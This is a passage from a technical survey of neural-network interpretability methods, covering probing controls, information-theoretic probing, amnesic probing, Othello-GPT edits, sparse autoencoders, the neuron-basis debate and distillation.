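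Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and knowing the word helps a great deal in guessing its tag. The first layer's higher accuracy therefore may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

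Researchers still use control tasks, and they adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model.

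But low selectivity does not prove that a result is wrong. A probe can memorise random tags only if the activations identify the word, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this seems to matter. Its prompt-based probe learned the random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite.

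### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard the probe has to work. Suppose two people both have the activations for a long list of words, but only one has the labels. That person sends the labels to the other in as few bits as possible:

1. Send a small first block of labels without compression.
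2. Let both people train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log<sub>2</sub> p bits.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when all the labels have arrived.

Eight yes-or-no labels take 8 bits to encode without compression. With a probe, the first two still take 1 bit each. If the probe then gives the correct labels a probability of 0.8 in the next block of two and 0.95 in the last block of four, these labels take about 0.32 and 0.07 bits each, and the total is about 2.9 bits. With random labels, the probabilities might be only 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of about 6.9 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy with enough data, but the shorter code shows that the first one found a regularity sooner.

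A second version of the method counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels, so it penalises a complicated probe directly. The two versions gave similar results. The table uses the second version and repeats the comparison of real and random tags in ELMo, this time with a larger probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
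|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbits | 267 kbits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbits | 470 kbits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbits | 612 kbits |

On the word vectors, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but code length still distinguished the two correctly. It did so for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, while accuracy was misleading for eight of them. Code length also separated a trained ELMo from a version with random weights above the word vectors. On the first layer in a second tagging dataset, accuracy differed only slightly, at 97.8% for the trained version and 95.7% for the random one, while the code lengths were 209 and 273 kbits respectively.

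### A layer cannot contain more information than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information a layer contains about a property, they argue, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Let T be a word's tag and R its activations. The mutual information between them is

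I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's average surprise at the correct tags, its cross-entropy, can never be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting it from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the information, and a better probe gives a closer one. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the structure or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

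But the same reasoning leads to an awkward result. A network computes its activations from the sentence S and nothing else, so the activations cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle also work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so nothing has been lost either. For the language model BERT,

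I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT<sup>−1</sup>(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever BERT has learned. Researchers would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but they would learn nothing about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT's activations add to fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. For English, the initial uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. Their probes reduced this to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by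 at most 12%.

In some languages BERT's measured advantage was negative. This is impossible in theory, since its activations also reveal which word they belong to. The likely cause is that the probes had limited training data and could not extract everything in BERT's activations. The results therefore depended on how easily a probe could extract information, even though the experiment was designed to measure the total amount.

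Ease of extraction is also the main reply to the theorem. The next layer can perform only simple computations on its input, so it matters whether the information is already in a form that layer can use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that probing research focus on defining ease of extraction properly, which they think is harder than counting a probe's layers. Code length is one candidate, since it measures how much data or how large a probe the task requires.

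The theorem confirms that the presence of information in a layer alone shows little about the network. A probe is informative when it shows that the network has made a property easier to read than it was in the input.

### Probes on random networks

Researchers can check whether training made a property easier to read by training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that they should do this routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the large number of statistical tests, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown.

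The proposed test needs B copies of the network, each with different random weights. If the probe does at least as well on k of them as on the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to three properties:

- *Sentiment.* Linear probes on every layer of BERT were much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. None was significantly better than probes on the 100 random networks, although the gap tended to widen in later layers.
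- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers of BERT passed the test, and their advantage was far smaller than it had looked next to always guessing the most common tag.
- *Places.* Here the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places around the world. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything after them. A probe on the word vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the random ones, and by the end the difference was statistically clear.

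The layers that failed the test may still contain the information, since much of it is available in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing counts all of this information, whereas a comparison with a random network measures what training added. Randomising the whole network tests the effect of all the training, but if the word vectors are kept, the comparison tests only what the later layers contribute.

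Given the results for places, some of Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.911 may come from the word vectors. But their model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, is more than 400 times larger than Pythia-160M, so the share could be quite different.

### Predicting the activations from the property

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why random networks support such accurate probes. A layer with random weights turns the input into many different non-linear features. With enough of these features, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth function of the input, including the property the researcher wants to find. A linear probe can therefore succeed because the layer is large, even if the network has learned nothing about the property.

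To distinguish the two cases, they also run the prediction backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the property z from the activations f, and its R² is the forward R². The reverse R² is the share of the variation in the activations that a linear function of the property can account for:

R²<sub>rev</sub> = 1 − E‖f − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

Here W and μ are the weights and constants that best predict the activations, and E is an average over inputs. Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs z, which has a variance of 1, and the second outputs something unrelated with a variance of 9. A probe can read z perfectly from the first unit, so the forward R² is 1. But z accounts for only a tenth of the layer's total variance, so the reverse R² is 0.1.

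They tested this in a simulation with two hidden numbers, each between −1 and 1. A fixed formula turned each pair into 256 wavy signals, which were the input to a small neural network. Some networks kept their random weights. Others were trained to output the two numbers through a weighted sum, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows the results for wide networks, with values for the random ones rounded.

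| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

An ordinary probe could not distinguish the three. With weight decay, nearly all of the network's variation encoded the two numbers, probably because reading a number from a direction with little variation requires large weights, which weight decay penalises. Without weight decay, the network did its task just as well but kept much of its other variation.

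To test real image models, the researchers generated cartoon scenes containing four people and two animals, whose positions they knew exactly. They drew every layout in two visual styles. In the vision transformer DINOv3, a linear probe recovered the positions with a forward R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was only 0.18, but this was still higher than the 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights.

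A reverse R² of 0.18 is hard to judge without knowing its maximum possible value. Twelve position values can explain no more variance than the twelve directions along which the activations vary most. In one of the two styles, those directions explained 61% of the variance and the reverse R² was 0.21, so positions explained about 35% of the maximum. With random weights, the corresponding figure was 5%.

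Probes trained on one style also worked fairly well on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Training had done more than provide a large set of features, though positions were far from dominating the representation. But on two of three standard test sets of simple shapes and objects, the trained model had a higher forward R² than the random one and a lower reverse R², so trained networks do not always score higher on the reverse measure.

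A low reverse R² is not a defect, because a general-purpose image model has to represent much more than the positions of a few figures. Larger versions of DINOv3 had a higher forward R² but a lower reverse R². Reverse R² also doesn't measure how much the network uses the information. In the two-unit example, the network's output could depend entirely on the first unit, even though that unit accounts for only a tenth of the variance.

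### When the probe detects something else

Even if training did produce the signal that a probe reads, that signal may not be the property the researcher had in mind. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this with probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "horse", "car" and "building", in the image classifier ResNet50. They trained an ordinary linear probe for each concept on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then trained a second probe using only images without the concept. For "horse", they trained it to separate 50 images that the first probe had wrongly labelled as containing a horse from other images without horses.

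On new images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", different concepts that appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from cues that merely accompany the concept, which for a horse might be fences and fields.

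Some of the overlap could have a more benign cause. A cow is a natural false positive for "horse", and a probe trained on cows may learn about legs and coats, which horses also have. But the experiment shows that a probe can reach 81% accuracy while having learned rather little about the concept itself.

Testing on data from another source can expose such cues. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* compared its probes for language proficiency with a simple model that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes' average agreement score was 0.141 higher than the simple model's on essays from familiar sources, but only 0.043 higher on essays from new sources.

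### Removing a property

A probe only observes the network, so none of these checks can show that the network uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to erase the property from the activations and measure how much worse the network becomes at its task. If w is a linear probe's direction and h is a list of activations, the erased version is

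h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

This projection sets the activation's component along w to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. With w = (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions may also contain information about the property. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. By then they may also have removed a lot of other information. In the example with two units, a second removal along (0, 1) would leave nothing. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

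They applied this to BERT's last layer, which BERT uses to predict the word at each position. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of words right. The table shows the results of removing each of six properties, some of them grammatical.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
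| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing the same number of random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information to predict words. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although a probe could detect them much better than chance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy, though six properties are too few to be sure.

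The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. Erasing them removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have destroyed other useful information.

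BERT learns by predicting hidden words, but the words were visible in the experiment above. When the words were hidden, BERT's accuracy was about 57% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. We therefore can't conclude that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may process them.

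### Measuring the effect of a direction

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can ask how the output would change if there were slightly more of it. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose in 2018. A concept activation vector is the direction v that a linear probe finds for a concept, such as stripes, scaled to a length of 1. The sensitivity of a category's score s to the concept is

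sensitivity = ∇s(h) · v

where ∇s(h) lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activation. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) for stripes, and for one photograph the "zebra" score rises at rates of 2 and 1. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so moving the activations by 0.1 along v would raise the score by about 0.2. For another photograph with rates of −1 and 0.5, the sensitivity is −0.2, and the same step would lower the score slightly. To describe how the network treats zebras in general, researchers report the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive.

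This measure connects the direction to the output, which a probe alone does not. But it describes only very small changes, and the network may respond differently to large ones. It also depends on having the right direction. If a probe for stripes has partly learned to detect grassland, a positive sensitivity might show that the network uses grassland. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this kind of misalignment in the type of probe that usually supplies these directions.

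### From reading the Othello board to editing it

The Othello-GPT experiment went further, because the researchers could predict exactly how the output should change. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "E3", never a board or the rules. Its top choice for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. It had not simply memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

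They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Trained network, best layer | Random network, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% wrong | 26.7% wrong |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.7% wrong | 25.4% wrong |

The larger probe's extra size barely improved its performance on the random network. The linear probe did poorly on the trained network largely because it had to predict colour instead of ownership. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same network.

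To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square, for instance a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there and no other change. Each step of the adjustment was

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, p(x) is the board according to the probe, B′ is the desired board, L measures the mismatch between p(x) and B′, and α is the step size. The procedure works like training a probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the activations change. The researchers had to repeat the edit in every later layer, because those layers bring in information from earlier moves that still reflects the old board.

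Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so the edited board gives a precise prediction of how the network's moves should change. They shifted as expected, which is stronger evidence that the network uses the probed information than erasing a property would give. Almost any careless change to the activations can make a network worse, but few would make it play correctly on a different board. The edit may still not work through the network's normal computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which similar edits produced the expected output by activating an alternative pathway.

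*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test, and they learned very similar features. This suggests that the original finding was not specific to one network. However, the result concerns what the models represent, so the evidence that they use those representations still comes mainly from the edits.

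### When nothing changes

If removing a property leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use that property, because it may have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the value. Someone who tests the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output.

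Changing a unit's value, instead of removing the unit, reveals the connection. When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. But we can choose this change because we know how the example is built. In a large network, the backups may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which changes will expose them. Amnesic probing partly addresses this by removing every direction in a layer from which a linear probe can read the property. It does not remove non-linear traces, or copies that reach the output without passing through that layer.

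A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white on Othello-GPT would have thought that training had added little information about the board. The choice of where to probe can be just as misleading, as Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*. They had the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B navigate simple mazes, writing out its reasoning before each step. Their probes predicted which of four directions the model would choose if it had to answer at a given token, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

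A linear probe was right 34.7% of the time at randomly chosen tokens. The researchers then selected tokens at which a separate readout of the activations gave high probability to words about direction. A linear probe trained and tested on those tokens was right 50.3% of the time, and a small neural network 62.1%. Probes still did better at such tokens when the researchers excluded direction words and the two tokens on either side of them, so the probes were not merely detecting words like "left" in the text. All these tests used the same model and property, but someone who had tried only a linear probe on random tokens could easily have concluded that the activations barely encoded the property.

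## Should one study neurons, directions or learned features?

Feature visualisation starts from a chosen unit or direction, and probing from a chosen layer and property. Neither method shows whether that choice matches a part the network computes with. The standard example of this problem is a polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

### Three features in two units

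The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, can represent cats, foxes and cars using three directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature moves the activations one step along its own direction.

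| | Cat | Fox | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read each feature with a ReLU unit that uses the feature's direction as its weights. A cat alone gives the activations (1, 0). The cat unit then outputs 1, while the fox and car units each receive −0.5, which the ReLU sets to 0. The two units in the earlier layer can therefore represent three features without error if the features appear one at a time. If a cat and a fox appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and fox units each output only 0.5. If all three appear, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and every unit outputs 0. Superposition therefore causes little error only when features seldom occur together.

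In this example, unit 1 changes with all three features and unit 2 changes with foxes and cars, but each of the three directions has a single meaning. If real networks work like this, researchers should study directions instead of units. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and only a few would be worth studying.

### Single units against random directions

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the photographs that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions, and judged the two sets equally meaningful. If so, units would be an arbitrary choice of what to study. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this quantitatively in *Network Dissection* (2017), using 63,305 images that people had labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%.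 They then divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept's labelled regions by the total area that the two covered together. They counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the score was above 0.04.

The threshold is low enough that a unit can pass when 70% of the pixels it marks lie outside the concept. For example, if a unit marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 200 and they share 30, the score is 30/270, or 0.11, which is enough to pass.

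The researchers then rotated the 256-dimensional activation space of a late layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the old units. Rotation preserves all the information, and the next layer could undo it, so the classifier's accuracy need not change. But the rotated axes matched far fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Units are therefore better to study than random directions, probably because the network applies its non-linear function to each unit separately. The experiment does not show whether carefully chosen directions would be better still.

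### Learning a dictionary without labels

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such directions automatically. Anthropic (2023) turned to learned features of this kind because it had concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The autoencoder is a small network of its own. It turns a layer's activations h into a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>h + b)

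ĥ = W<sub>d</sub>z

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z<sub>i</sub>

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries of z, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few. Each entry of z has a fixed direction, one column of W<sub>d</sub>, and these columns form the dictionary. In the example with two units, a good dictionary would have three directions. The activations for a fox, (−0.5, 0.87), would become z = (0, 1, 0), and the autoencoder would rebuild them from the fox direction alone.

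An autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations, whereas a probe needs examples labelled for a property that someone chose in advance. An autoencoder can therefore find features that nobody thought to look for. However, these features come without names, so a person or a language model has to name each one, usually from the inputs that activate it most. Those inputs can mislead in the same ways as they do for single units.

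The objective also doesn't require the learned directions to match human concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can be large, sparse and made of nearly perpendicular directions without any of them matching a human concept.

### Do learned features improve on probes?

If an autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses, a probe built on those concepts should need fewer examples and be more robust. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and ran the texts through language models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They then compared probes that used the ordinary activations with probes that used only the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

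They chose conditions in which the autoencoder should help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They imagined a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to the test set. They then asked whether adding autoencoder probes to that researcher's options raised the test score. They didn't judge the methods by which one won on a given dataset, because with 113 datasets each method will win some by luck.

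It did not do so consistently in any of the four conditions. The researchers also found that simple methods without an autoencoder exposed mislabelled data and spurious cues about as well as the autoencoder features, which had at first seemed good at this. An ordinary probe is therefore the better default for a property that someone can already name and label. The study provides less evidence about exploration, where there is no label to train a probe on.

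Part of the explanation may be that the autoencoder discards information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually made the language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

### Features that only look meaningful

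Heap, Lawson and colleagues gave a stronger reason for caution in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They then scored the features automatically, using one language model to describe each feature and another to predict from the description where it activates. The scores were similar for the trained and random models. As with probes on random networks, the signal can come from the input alone. An autoencoder can find a feature for "river" in an untrained network, and the description "the word river" will be accurate although the network has learned nothing.

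Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this kind of score to images. They divided each photograph into patches, had a model caption every patch, and trained autoencoders on the patch activations of the vision models DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. They gave a language model the captions and activations for five of the photographs that most activated a feature, and had it guess the concept. They then gave the language model acting as simulator that guess, along with the captions of five other strongly activating photographs and five random ones, and had it predict the activation of each patch. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The researchers checked it against human judgement in a user study.

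The usual measures, including reconstruction error, the number of active features and the similarity of dictionary directions, correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. A paper that reports only that its autoencoder is sparse and reconstructs well has therefore not shown that people can understand its features.

A feature may respond to something simpler than its description suggests, even when the description is convincing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature, such as "wait", and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed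 reasoning features. The rest all failed further tests, in which a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

The sparsity penalty itself favours such cues. Suppose reasoning moves the activations by 1 along one direction for the word "wait", and by 0.1 along each of 100 other directions for the content. The two parts are equally large, since 100 × 0.1² = 1². If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, minimising the penalised objective lowers each entry by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.2, the entry for "wait" falls from 1 to 0.9, and all 100 entries for the content become zero.

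### The renewed case for neurons

As these doubts about learned features accumulated, several groups returned to studying neurons, which the features were meant to replace. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A "neuron" here is a unit in the hidden layer of an MLP, a small network inside each layer of the model.

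In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 from the start. Cammarata had helped to write *Zoom In*, which presented a circuit where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog units, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later unit uses that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

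The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Hardly any units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When the network was retrained with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of that layer's units. Units in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. If superposition results from a shortage of units, they should have mixed more unrelated features instead.

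Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that examined neuron "poles", each being one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Earlier results were far worse. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

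Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. The definition of a job matters a great deal, because the essay explains most of the remaining oddities by how a neuron's job grew. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the combination reasonable, but nobody who knew only the first stage would predict the last. Even when a neuron's history makes sense, it can be hard to describe the neuron well enough to predict its behaviour on new text.

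In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap instead measured what a neuron contributes to the output. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

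Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the output "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but does one thing if judged by its output. Someone who wants to know how the model produces "John" can treat the neuron as a unit, but someone who has seen it respond only to passwords will not expect it to respond to the Gospels. Because the two measures differ, the 1% does not confirm Cammarata's 90%.

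Directions are still needed even if neurons are clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Researchers often train probes and autoencoders on the residual stream, so those who favour neurons and those who favour directions or learned features could both be right about the part of the model they study. Neurons also share the weakness of autoencoder features in detecting a known property. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though the neurons needed no labels.

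### Counting each sign separately

The units of InceptionV1 use ReLU, so they have no negative activations. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which is near zero when closed, and a second number that can have either sign, so the activation can be positive or negative. A neuron that adds a vector w when positive adds −w when negative, and later layers can respond to the two differently. The "John" neuron has its effect through negative activations, and an automatic description of when it activates did not mention John.

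Describing each sign of a unit separately is sensible, but it changes the score. In the two-unit layer above, neither unit has a single meaning, so the layer scores 0 out of 2 by unit. Unit 2 is positive only for foxes and negative only for cars, and unit 1 is positive only for cats. Only unit 1's negative side has two meanings, foxes and cars. The layer therefore scores 3 out of 4 by sign, although it is in superposition by construction.

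If Cammarata's figure is right and 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each sign, depending on whether the remaining poles fall on the same neurons. But a neuron's two jobs may be unrelated, so the figure is compatible with most neurons doing two different things.

### How much of the model has anyone covered?

A clear description of one neuron, direction or feature is little evidence of how much of the model such descriptions explain together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came closest to measuring this. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role. Given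 a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

They also tested whether descriptions could replace the neurons. They removed a neuron, then restored its strong activations using values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The result is good for a single neuron, but a model uses many at once.

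inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many. Across 23 open models, the question was how many neurons each must keep per token for the error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which looks like progress towards simplicity. The number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. An explanation of a single predicted token in that model could involve hundreds of thousands of descriptions, each slightly wrong, plus an account of how the neurons interact.

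Coverage is also the main reason the experts disagree. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates, according to *Media Monitor*, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. That can be true even if 90% of poles have one main job, because a list of parts and their jobs does not explain what the parts compute together. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete explanation of this kind. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team's priorities had moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

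## How is a neural network distilled into a model people can read?

In its basic form, distillation only requires the student model to reproduce the network's outputs, so researchers do not have to decide whether neurons, directions or learned features are the right parts to study.

### Cheap students and readable students

Developers usually distil a network to get a smaller model that costs less to run, not to explain the original. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the larger network's outputs. Part of this improvement came from the larger network's training on slightly shifted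 images, which the smaller network never saw. The smaller network is almost as accurate as the larger one, but with 1,600 hidden units it is no easier to read.

Distillation for explanation restricts the student model to a form that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a set of curves. The restriction usually makes the student a worse copy of the network, so researchers have to measure how much the two differ.

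### Soft labels and temperature

The student can learn from the teacher's soft labels, which give a probability for every category, instead of only from hard labels, which name a single category. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but much less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The small probabilities therefore contain information about which categories the teacher treats as similar.

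A network computes these probabilities from its scores with the softmax formula:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the score for category i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The first row of the table shows scores that the classifier of dogs, cats and wolves might give a photograph of a dog.

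| | Dog | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 3 | 0 |
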